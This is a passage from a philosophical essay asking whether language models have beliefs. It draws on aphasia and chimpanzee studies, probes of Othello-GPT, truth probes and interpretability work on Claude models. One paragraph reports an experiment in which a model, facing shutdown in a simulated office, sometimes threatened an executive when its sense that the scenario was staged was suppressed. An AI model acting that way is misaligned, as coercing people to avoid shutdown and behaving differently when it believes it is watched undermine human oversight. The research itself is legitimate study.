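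Subtraction has a similar structure, because 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles. So the researchers gave the men pairs of subtractions like these, along with pairs of divisions. They also gave them problems with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), which someone working from left to right would get wrong.

| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (out of 100, chance is 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
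| Written reversible sentences (out of 100, chance is 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Reversible subtractions (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Reversible divisions (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men made some mistakes with brackets, but only seven in total came from working left to right. In another test, S.O., a former university professor, had to keep writing larger numbers without reaching the next whole number. He wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and 2.999, then went back to adding digits at the end. He probably wasn't using number words to do this, because he could write the correct word for a quantity only 14% of the time, although he always wrote the correct digit.

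Digits are still a notation that people learn from one another, and a sceptic might not regard a correct sum as much of a belief. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports a better example. S.A. and P.R., apparently two of the same men, judged from pictures whether an event was plausible, such as a police officer arresting a criminal rather than the other way round. They did this well, so they could still draw on what they took the world to be like, even though they lacked the grammar to say who was arresting whom.

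Other studies of aphasia give less support to the idea that people can think without language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes patients who did badly on a test in which people choose the piece that completes a visual pattern. They had particular trouble when they had to work out how several features were related. Language may normally help with this sort of reasoning, or a stroke that damages language may often damage nearby tissue that reasoning needs. It is hard to tell from a group's average which explanation is right.

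But a few clear cases are enough to show that an adult can reason without grammar. They can't show that anyone could have developed that ability without language. Varley and colleagues allow that number words may help children acquire ideas about numbers, and Davidson could say the same of beliefs in general.

### Chimpanzees and the rattling box

A better test of Davidson's view needs a creature that has never interpreted anyone's speech. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues studied chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. An experimenter hid food in one of two places and gave the chimpanzee a clue. The chimpanzee chose a place, received a clue that favoured the other one, and chose again. According to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, a weak clue might be the sound of food in a shaken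 box, and a strong clue might be a direct view of the food.

The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new clue was stronger than the old one and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. An animal that only followed the latest clue would switch every time. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a talk on what appears to be the same research, gives results for two such experiments with 15 chimpanzees. In both, a difference in switching this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

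These results fit a simple rule, "Go to the place with the strongest clue so far", which a chimpanzee could follow without keeping track of what made a clue strong. Another experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, made that explanation harder to accept. Each chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which would explain the noise, or a leaf, which wouldn't. In a visual version, the chimpanzee seemed to see food through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen.

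The stone and the picture removed the chimpanzees' reason for choosing the first place without giving them a new reason to think the food was in the other. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often after seeing them than after seeing the leaf or the clear screen. A rule such as "Leave the box if something inedible comes out" would treat the stone and the leaf alike. According to the talk, chimpanzees also took account of whether a rival had seen evidence before choosing, but the statistical evidence for this was much weaker (p = 0.043).

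Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that this behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. If he is right, chimpanzees have at least a basic grasp of having been misled that they didn't get by talking, and Davidson's fourth premise would then be doubtful. If he is wrong, chimpanzees drop a view when its support disappears without having any concept of belief. Dropping unsupported views is a large part of what philosophers require of a believer, so requiring the concept as well looks unnecessary.

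Davidson still has a point about the dog and the oak. Christopher Krupenye, a researcher who wasn't involved in the chimpanzee study, said it is unclear how animals without language could represent a claim such as "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple in the box". They may think mainly in pictures, so an English sentence may describe a chimpanzee's belief only roughly. But a state that is hard to put into English can still guide a search for food and change with the evidence.

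### Super-Spartans and weather watchers

Every patient and animal so far did something that researchers could detect. Philosophers have also imagined creatures that show nothing at all.

Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1963) argues against the view that being in pain is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", who have trained themselves for years to suppress every wince and cry. They feel pain as much as anyone does, and if asked, they say so in a calm and pleasant voice. He then imagined "super-super-Spartans", who won't even admit that they feel pain and pretend not to know what the word means. He supposed that scientists might detect their pain by decoding their brain waves, using a technique that already worked on ordinary people.

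Putnam's example is about pain, but it also applies to belief, since a super-super-Spartan who burns her hand believes that she has burnt it. Her case goes further than Ines's secret because she hides every sign of her belief for life. Unlike a creature with no dispositions, though, she wants to cry out, and she would if she stopped caring about her community's code. She also has to notice the pain and remember the code in order to hide it, so her silence depends on what she believes.

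In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson removes those dispositions too. His weather watchers are rooted to the ground and incapable of any behaviour. They have no tendency to act, not even a suppressed one. They feel the rain and the sun, form opinions about whether the clouds will clear, and hope that they will. Their beliefs can still differ from their hopes, because a watcher who expects rain is surprised by a dry evening, while one who only hopes for rain is disappointed.

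Dispositionalists can reply that the watchers still have dispositions to feel and to infer. Davidson would object to the story itself, asking what makes a watcher's thought a thought about rain rather than about wetness on her skin, if she has never checked her reactions against anyone else's. Strawson also stipulates that the watchers have thoughts, so he can't cite anything they do as evidence. If the story makes sense, it shows that behaviour isn't part of what "thought" means. But it doesn't help us find out which real things that never act have thoughts, so it doesn't support the claim that rocks might.

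### What the scanner results depended on

The patients confirm what Ines's secret suggested, that a lack of communication doesn't show a lack of thought. But it doesn't follow that a language model has beliefs. When Owen and colleagues scanned the woman who couldn't respond, they already knew that human brains can imagine tennis. They had scanned volunteers imagining it, and the volunteers could say afterwards what they had imagined. The researchers only needed to find out whether one injured brain could still do what human brains normally do. Varley and colleagues likewise knew that their patients had been able to count and reason before their strokes. Even Putnam's scientists test their decoding on ordinary people first.

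Researchers have less evidence with chimpanzees, but they can draw on our shared ancestry and similar brains. When a chimpanzee leaves the rattling box after seeing the stone, we can reasonably suspect that something in its head resembles what would happen in ours.

Researchers have no comparable starting point for language models. Owen and colleagues could compare their patient with volunteers who had just imagined a game of tennis, but there is no group of networks that everyone agrees have beliefs and whose internal states could be recorded for comparison. A model's fluent answers can't replace the volunteers' reports, because whether those answers express beliefs is itself disputed. Researchers can still examine a network's internal states, but they have to argue for what would count as a belief there.

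## What has been found inside models

Researchers can't compare a network with a group of known believers, so they first need a reason to look for beliefs inside it. The way networks compute provides one reason.

### The same computation with or without a chat window

The argument starts from the representationalist's idea that a state is a belief because of the role it plays:

1. An internal state is the kind of state it is because of what causes it and what it causes in the rest of the computation.
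2. With the same weights and the same text, a network carries out the same computation whether a program shows the result in a chat window, copies it into a spreadsheet or throws it away.
3. So the state has the same causes and the same effects inside the network in each case.
4. So whether the state is belief-like doesn't depend on the interface.

In the New Orleans example, if some state in the chatbot's network represents that the city is in Louisiana, the same state will occur when the essay-scoring program runs the same text. Conversely, if the scoring program's run contains nothing like a belief, running the text in a chat window won't add one.

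The second step applies only when the weights and the text are identical. Developers usually train a chatbot's weights further for conversation, and that training could change what the states do.

The first step is easier to dispute. Ines's belief that the pot is full can lead her to go to the kitchen, and a role confined to the network leaves out effects like that. Other philosophers would add that what a state is about depends partly on its connection to things outside. But both objections require a link to the world, and a chat window alone provides very little of one.

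Even if every step of the argument is right, it doesn't show that any network contains a belief-like state. Shanahan denies that the mechanisms inside a bare model can be sensitive to truth. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that he is inferring how a system works from what its developers trained it to do, and they treat the question as empirical.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually use a probe to find out what a model represents internally. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that reads stories keeps track of whether a door is open. She runs thousands of stories through it and records the vector at one layer after the last word of each story. She labels each vector "open" or "shut", trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector alone, and tests it on new stories. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to scanning people's brains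 while they consider a claim and trying to tell from the scans whether they believe it.

The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number in the vector by a fixed weight and add up the results, which measures how far the vector extends in a particular direction. A non-linear probe is a small neural network that can find more complicated patterns, but it can also compute more of the answer itself, rather than detect what the model has already computed.

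A probe may be able to tell from a network's internal vector whether a door in a story is open, even if the network never works this out. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the vector might preserve only the words of the story, and a powerful probe might learn to infer from them whether the door is open. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which also carries traces of its input. If the probe does equally well on that network, its success shows nothing about what the trained network learned.

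A state can also carry information that the network never uses. To check for this, researchers change the state and see whether the network's output changes. In a simplified example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a probe finds that the first number in a vector is 1 when a square on a game board holds a black disc, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it holds a white disc. The researcher stops the network partway through, changes the 1 to −1, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the network's next move would make sense with a white disc on that square, the network was probably using that number to keep track of the colour.

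Researchers have to predict specifically how changing an internal state will change the output, because damaging a network also changes its output. After "I ate these", for example, a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change the state that marks "these" as plural, "apple" should become the more probable of the two, and the model shouldn't start producing nonsense.

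### A network that plays no one

The best-known use of these methods involves Othello, a board game for two players. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line. The trapped discs change colour, and a disc may change colour many times in a game. A move that traps nothing is illegal, so a player has to know the current colour of the discs to work out which moves are legal.

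In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello. Its training text was 20 million games, each written as a list of squares, from a program that chose legal moves at random. The text did not include the rules, mention a board, or show that C5 is next to C6.

After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This copy's predictions for games it had never seen were illegal 0.02% of the time.

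The network would have to keep track of colour changes that the list of moves doesn't state. D5, one of the four central squares, starts with a white disc. If Black opens at C5, Black traps this disc and turns it black. If White answers at C6, White traps it along a diagonal and turns it white again. The network's input is only "C5, C6". It has no token for D5, because the central squares are full from the start and can't be played.

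Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. Always predicting "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, not much better than on an untrained network. The best non-linear probes had an error rate of only 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on the untrained network. If the probes themselves had been computing the board from the moves, they should have done much better on the untrained network too, unless its internal states encoded the moves in a form the probes couldn't use.

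The researchers then took a game in progress and adjusted the network's internal state until the probe read a chosen square differently. They listed the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of the network's top predictions, and counted as errors every legal move missing from the predictions and every illegal move among them. Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, so the network couldn't have been recalling a game. The average there fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

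When the researchers changed a square's colour at one layer, the next layer could change it back, so they had to repeat the edit at each later layer. The network was still processing the list of moves, which implied the original colour. We would expect this of a state that depends on the evidence, but it may only mean that the network stores the same information in several places.

### Mine and yours

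Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated, non-linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the form was simple and linear. The earlier probes had missed this because they classified discs as black or white, while the network marks them as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

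Because the players take turns, a black disc that nobody touches is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so no single direction could stand for "black" throughout a game. This explains why the linear probes failed. When Nanda and colleagues used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached up to 99.6% accuracy. Editing the network's board also became much easier. Adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the vector for "empty" removed a disc just as effectively.

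A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, much as a negative brain scan was weak evidence that a patient couldn't follow instructions. If researchers had stopped at the linear probes of 2022, they could have wrongly reported that the network didn't represent the board.

The network seems to use both its internal representation of the board and some shortcuts, as people do when they play. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network had often settled on its legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where they could read the whole board correctly. A shortcut may be enough by then, because a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves as the board fills up. But editing the representation still changed the network's moves late in the game, with an average of only 0.112 mistakes.

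In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) looked for evidence that didn't depend on probes, because probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and tested whether a simple mathematical transformation could line up one model's internal states with another's. The match was very close. This makes the board representation less likely to be a quirk of one small network, but it is weaker evidence than the edits, since two models could share a way of encoding moves that doesn't represent the board. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of attempts failed even with the most training data, compared with under 0.1% for single moves.

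Othello-GPT has no user to communicate with, and it learned from games whose moves a program chose at random. Yet researchers can read a board position from its internal states, and that position changes with every move. So a network can track a changing situation, and use the result, without any communicative intent.

This is limited evidence about revision. When D5 changes colour, the network's state changes because the situation has changed, as Ines's does when she hears someone pouring away the coffee. Ines can also learn that she was wrong all along, because what she saw in the pot was tea. Othello-GPT can't learn this about an earlier move, because every token in its input represents a move that was made and no token can retract one.

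A sceptic might add that the list of Othello moves is a tiny language and the board is only its grammar. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a model of Othello may not be a model of how physical things behave, but they point to other work that is closer to what people usually mean by a world. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes on Llama 2 could place cities on a map and events in date order, although the model had learned from text alone.

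An experiment by Shai and colleagues is more relevant to credence. They trained networks on sequences from a process with hidden states. This is like listening to someone in another room call out coin tosses while switching between two biased coins. An ideal listener would keep adjusting her credence about which coin was in use. The networks' internal states were arranged in the pattern that such credences would form, even when that pattern was extremely intricate.

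### Looking for a mark of truth

To have beliefs about cities, penguins and coffee pots, a language model would need something more general than a representation of a board. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and helps determine the model's output.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a model's internal states whether sentences such as "Penguins can fly" were true or false. The probes did very well on new sentences of the same kind, but Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes failed even after some training on other negated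 sentences.

The probes may have been detecting something like whether the words of a sentence belong together, but they were not detecting truth. "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together whether or not the sentence also contains "not".

Burns and colleagues had tried a different method in 2022 that didn't require labeled sentences. They searched the internal states for a feature that consistently took opposite values for a statement and its negation. This method proved fragile too. Levinstein and Herrmann think this is because many properties besides truth follow the same pattern. For instance, if most Westerners believe that Paris is the capital of France, they don't believe that it isn't.

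Probes have a more basic problem than negation. To train or test one, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Those sentences also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe could be detecting any of these properties instead of truth. Researchers can't separate them with a sentence such as "String theory is correct", because they don't know whether it is true. Popular misconceptions would help a little, since many people believe them even though they are false, but expert opinion would still match the truth.

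In 2023, Marks and Tegmark included negated sentences in their tests. They also asked a model whether a statement was true while changing the internal state that seemed to mark it as true into one that seemed to mark it as false. If such a change makes the model's answers systematically worse, the model was probably using that state. But the direction that separated true from false statements was different for positive and negated sentences, even when both were about cities. One explanation they offered was that models represent truth separately for different kinds of statement.

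These results come from models that are now several years old. More recent tests address the harder question of whether the mark tracks what the model accepts or what is true. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in models, and ordinary truth probes mostly classified them as true, which suggests that the mark tracks what the model accepts. That would be an error if the probes were meant to detect facts, but a belief detector should give this result because people's false beliefs seem true to them. However, the same probes also classified claims from persuasive prompts as true, and models abandoned those claims when challenged. The best of these tests therefore support a mark that shows what the model is currently going along with, but they don't establish that it shows what the model will maintain under challenge.

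### Words a model is ready to say

A probe can find only what researchers think to look for, as the black and white discs showed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues published a method called the Jacobian lens, which starts from the model's own vocabulary. They used it mainly on Anthropic's Claude models.

The lens measures how a very small change in an internal state would affect the network's final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

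$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

Here *h* with the subscripts *ℓ* and *t* is the internal state at layer *ℓ* after token *t*, and the other *h* is the final state at the same token or a later one. Multiplying an internal state by this average and converting the result into word scores gives a list of the words the state would generally make the model more likely to say. The averaging matters because a state might lead to a certain word in one sentence by accident, and the lens is meant to pick out states that make the model ready to use the word whenever it is relevant.

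Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered "6". Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new middle step 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

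The pattern for "ant" might have worked only because it already contained part of the pattern for "6". The researchers tested this by also swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

The same state can also serve several purposes. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state for "France" with the one for "China", the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The marine bacterium's magnet, by contrast, only steers. This flexibility is much of what separates a belief from a simple trigger, but the swaps often failed. Across 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when the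 researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

A belief needs a whole claim that the system takes to be true, and the lens gives only single words, so a word in the lens doesn't amount to a belief. When the researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. Nobody would infer from this that Claude took the painting, or anything else, to be an orange.

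Some results come closer to being evidence of belief. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, returns to the simulated office in which a model learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and the model never threatened the executive. When the researchers suppressed these patterns and others like them, it sometimes threatened him. A natural explanation is that Claude took the situation to be staged and behaved accordingly, without telling anyone. But the words alone don't show what Claude took to be fake, and suppressing the patterns may have changed its behaviour in other ways.

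Another experiment is harder to describe in terms of belief. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Its answers suggest that it believes the passage is in French, while its continuation suggests that it doesn't. A dispositionalist can say that Claude is somewhere between believing this and not believing it, but a representationalist has to decide which of the two internal states is the belief, or accept that both are.

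The lens also helps with the gap in the interface argument, which is that a chatbot's weights differ from those of a network trained only to continue text, so its states might play a different role. Anthropic reports that the network already has this set of flexible, reportable states before it is trained as an assistant. The later training changes what they contain. For example, when a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication, "WARNING" appears in the assistant's states while it is still reading the message, but appears in the earlier network's states only when the reply begins.

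The lens finds these states by their effect on words, but this doesn't show that they are tied to communication, because someone can be ready to say a word without intending to tell anybody anything. Ines, for example, is ready to say that the office is closing but doesn't intend to.

These findings call for caution because the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Anthropic's researchers did most of the experiments on Anthropic's own models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda has independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory inspired the research, see close parallels with the human brain. They also mention an earlier finding that a model's explanation of how it adds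 two numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them. A model's reports about its own states can therefore be wrong, even if some of those states are available for it to report.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging experiments like these, and say that an internal state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. They wrote the standards for states that mark sentences as true or false, but Othello-GPT is a useful test case because researchers know so much about it.

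| Standard | What it requires | How Othello-GPT does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the system should get right | Very well: up to 99.6% of squares |
| Coherence | The state is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | Partly tested, within a very narrow range |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read the state in the same way across different subjects | Hardly tested, because there is only one subject |
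| Use | The system uses the state, in the way one would use a belief, to determine its output | Very well: edits change its moves as predicted |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have plenty of false beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a system succeeds. They acknowledge that it might be fairer to ask whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given what it has read. A model that has read 40,000 documents recommending the wrong oven temperature would do better by that standard. But testing what a model should conclude from most of the internet is much harder than checking whether its beliefs about Paris are true.

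Coherence is difficult to test in Othello-GPT because nobody can ask it whether D5 is black *and* E4 is white. The closest equivalent to rewording a question is reaching the same board through a different order of moves. A network that tracked the game correctly would represent the same board either way, and the probes' accuracy suggests that Othello-GPT usually does. However, the consistency of the answers for a single square comes from the probe, which has to divide its confidence among three options. Goldstein and Levinstein cite tests by Vafa and colleagues, on tasks that included Othello, in which models that performed well still varied in how coherent their internal representations were.

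Whether Othello-GPT meets even a modest version of uniformity depends on how researchers describe the board. If they label the pieces black and white, the directions flip with every turn, which Herrmann and Levinstein would count as two different codes. If they use "mine" and "yours" instead, one code works throughout the game. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this sort of dependence and say that uniformity is partly a matter of what is useful to the people reading the network. But that makes uniformity a strange condition for belief, because it's hard to see why Othello-GPT should have come closer to believing anything in 2023, when Nanda and colleagues found a better way to read it.

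The Othello network meets the standard of use most convincingly, but this standard is also the hardest to test in a chatbot. The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should follow from an altered board. If researchers change what a chatbot takes to be true, the right prediction depends on the chatbot's goal. A chatbot whose goal is to inform and one whose goal is to deceive would both use a true belief, but they would say different things.

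The four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein published in a philosophy journal in 2025 don't include revision. They require a state to be coherent at one time but leave open how it should change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that philosophers disagree more about rules for changing beliefs than about rules for beliefs at a single moment, and that methods for tracking a model's beliefs over time were still undeveloped. They do think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation. So a state could do well on all four standards and still fail Helton's test, if it was accurate, coherent and useful but no evidence could change it. Sheryl's view about the market would have been such a state until the market moved.

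### A map with nothing to do

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that different theories place on mental representation: a state must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and come from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. For the fourth, they describe an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 examples of grid positions labelled with northerly or easterly directions. GPT-3 could then label southerly and westerly positions correctly, so it had captured something of how the directions relate to one another. The fifth condition concerns a state's history, which the first step of the interface argument leaves out, but a chat window doesn't change that history either.

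They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models also have robust dispositions to act. They think nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of the two. To assess dispositions, they ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that the model is pursuing goals. They think models' behaviour in games suggests that this may be so, but they don't find the evidence decisive.

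They also say that questions about representation are mainly about the model, while questions about dispositions to act are mainly about the chatbot built on it. If so, the interface argument settles less than it appeared to. The state that represents New Orleans being in Louisiana is the same in the chat and in the scoring program. But if a belief must also be ready to guide action, that state might be part of a belief in a system that can book a flight but not in one that only marks essays.

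A defender of the argument can reply that the scoring program's weights would help to book the flight if somebody connected them to the right software, just as the man in the scanner would have answered questions aloud if he could have moved his mouth. The comparison is imperfect, because he had goals that his injury kept him from acting on. Othello-GPT represents the board accurately, but nobody has shown that it has goals. Li and colleagues didn't train it to win. Even the version they trained on championship games, which responds to squares that matter for strategy as well as legality, learned to predict what strong players do.

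## Whether the inside of a system should decide the matter

Othello-GPT has an accurate internal representation of the board but does very little that looks like believing. A chatbot talks like someone with thousands of beliefs, but researchers understand only fragments of what goes on inside it. We have to decide how much a system's internal workings matter before we can say which of the two comes closer to believing anything. Some people credit language models with human-like capacities and others see shallow pattern matching, and Millière and Buckner trace this wider dispute to deep disagreements about what cognition is. The best-known argument for looking inside a system is much older than language models.

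### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation without working anything out. Its programmers write down and store every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. If the user types "Is there any coffee?", it might find a conversation that continues "Yes, the pot's full" and print that.

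The machine would pass any test of conversation that lasted an hour or less, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. It doesn't seem to have beliefs either. If Tom adds that somebody has just poured the coffee away, the machine prints a fitting reply by moving further along a stored conversation, but it has no state about the pot that his news could change. A person and the machine could type exactly the same words, so Block concluded that whether something thinks depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

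No real language model is such a table. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of only 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. The number of possible texts is

$$50{,}000^{100} = (5 \times 10^4)^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

Most possible 100-token texts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^100 sensible texts, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Llama 3.3 70B has about 7 × 10^10 weights, far too few to store a table of its possible replies, so it has to compute most of them.

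Block knew that nobody could build his machine. His argument required only that it be possible, because his target was the view that thinking consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. The example gives us much less reason to doubt a real system that answers questions nobody has asked before. But a model could still contain a partial table. It may have memorised the answer to a famous exam question and worked out the answer to an obscure one, and the two may look the same to a reader. To find out which answers were memorised, an examiner can reword the questions or look at what happens in the network.

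### Signs of belief that come from human text

A more practical worry is that a language model can learn in training to concede points, give reasons and hedge by copying people, so it would show these signs of belief whether or not it believed anything. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have raised the same problem about sentience, which they call the gaming problem. It doesn't arise with the chimpanzees who left the rattling box, because they didn't learn their behavior from descriptions of people weighing evidence.

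This is a good reason to ignore phrases such as "I'm fairly sure". It's a weaker reason to ignore a model's fitting answers to a dozen differently worded questions about a patient it has never read about. No writer has supplied those answers, so the network has to compute something that keeps them consistent, and keeping answers consistent is a large part of what beliefs do in people. If we dismissed every sign that a human writer might also show, no behaviour could count as evidence of belief.

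The worry applies less to evidence from inside a network. The first stage of training rewards a network only for predicting human text, so it can't reward an internal state merely for looking like a belief.

### Searle's room

John Searle thought that no such evidence could be enough. In 1980, he imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English and boxes of Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rule book to look up which characters to send back, going only by their shapes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

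Searle's argument applies to every program, whereas Block objected to a lookup table and might be satisfied by a better program. If Searle's argument works, we learn only that a network has more symbols than we thought when we find a representation of an Othello board inside it. Searle did think that the inside of a system matters, but he meant the biological powers of brains, which probing will not find in a computer.

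The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's critics say that the memorised program might produce understanding that the man can't access. I don't think anyone's first reaction to such a strange case is good evidence of whether it involves understanding.

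One step towards Searle's conclusion fails, because a system can understand something that none of its parts understands. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's remark that "Each of your host cells is a mindless mechanism", yet some people made of such cells understand Chinese. This doesn't show that the system in the room understands anything.

Searle also made the point by comparing three statements, in a later passage that *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) quotes. "I am thirsty" describes a real mental state. "My lawn is thirsty" is a metaphor. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. On Searle's view, a network's internal states could have at most this last kind of meaning, which they get from people who interpret them.

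Othello-GPT is a slight problem for this argument, because the state that marks a disc as "mine" affected the network's moves before anybody had interpreted it. Searle could reply that the state affected the moves only as a cog affects a clock, and that we are the ones who interpret it as being about a disc. But a sceptic could say the same about a pattern of firing neurons. Searle thought that biology makes the difference, and left it to science to find out how. Until somebody can say which biological property makes the difference, we can't check whether a computer could have it or something equivalent.

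### Judging a system by what it does

Interpretationists start from a system's behavior. List reports Dennett's view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" when we treat it as having beliefs and aims is by definition an intentional system. On this view, what goes on inside the system matters only if it affects how well we can predict it this way.

Block's machine is a problem for this view, since treating it as a believer would predict its replies very well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, borrow a distinction from the philosopher William Child that suggests a solution. A pure interpretationist thinks that being interpretable as a believer is enough for belief. A supplemented interpretationist thinks it is enough only if certain background conditions hold, and she could require that the system not look up its replies in a table. Every real system meets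 this condition, so adding it wouldn't change her verdict on any of them. But if one fact about a system's inside can rule out belief however the system behaves, she needs to explain why other internal facts can't.

Many people also dislike the idea that a system's beliefs depend on what an interpreter finds useful. List keeps Dennett's method but shifts the emphasis to whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent, which makes the answer depend less on the interpreter. Dennett didn't count a simple device like a thermometer as a believer, because saying that it believes it is cold explains it no better than treating it as an instrument.

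Schwitzgebel looks at dispositions because they are what we care about when we ask what somebody believes. A colleague who asks whether Ines believes the pot is full wants to know what she will say, where she will walk and what would surprise her. He would not care whether her brain stores the information as a sentence or as a map.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish Schwitzgebel's theory from narrower ones, such as Robert Stalnaker's. Stalnaker held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it, together with your other beliefs, were true. For example, if Ines wants coffee and believes the pot is full, she is disposed to go to the kitchen, because going there would get her coffee if the pot were full. On that account, even a fairly simple program that adjusts its actions to reach a goal might have beliefs. Schwitzgebel also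 includes dispositions to reason and to have conscious experiences, so on his theory a system with the right behaviour and reasoning but no possible experiences would be a borderline case of a believer. His theory also handles Block's machine better than a purely behavioural one could, because the machine has no tendency to infer anything.

The best argument for these views is the risk of requiring too much for belief. Block himself named two opposite mistakes: liberalism, crediting things with minds they don't have, and chauvinism, denying minds to things because they are built differently from us. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms. If we required a believer to have something like a hippocampus, or to store sentences in an inner language, we might rule out the octopus because of its anatomy. We might also rule out an alien that learned English and argued with us.

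In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it. This view is more liberal than most. Anyone who holds it has to accept that Block's machine thinks or explain why a lookup table can't provide the right architecture.

### Starting from conversation

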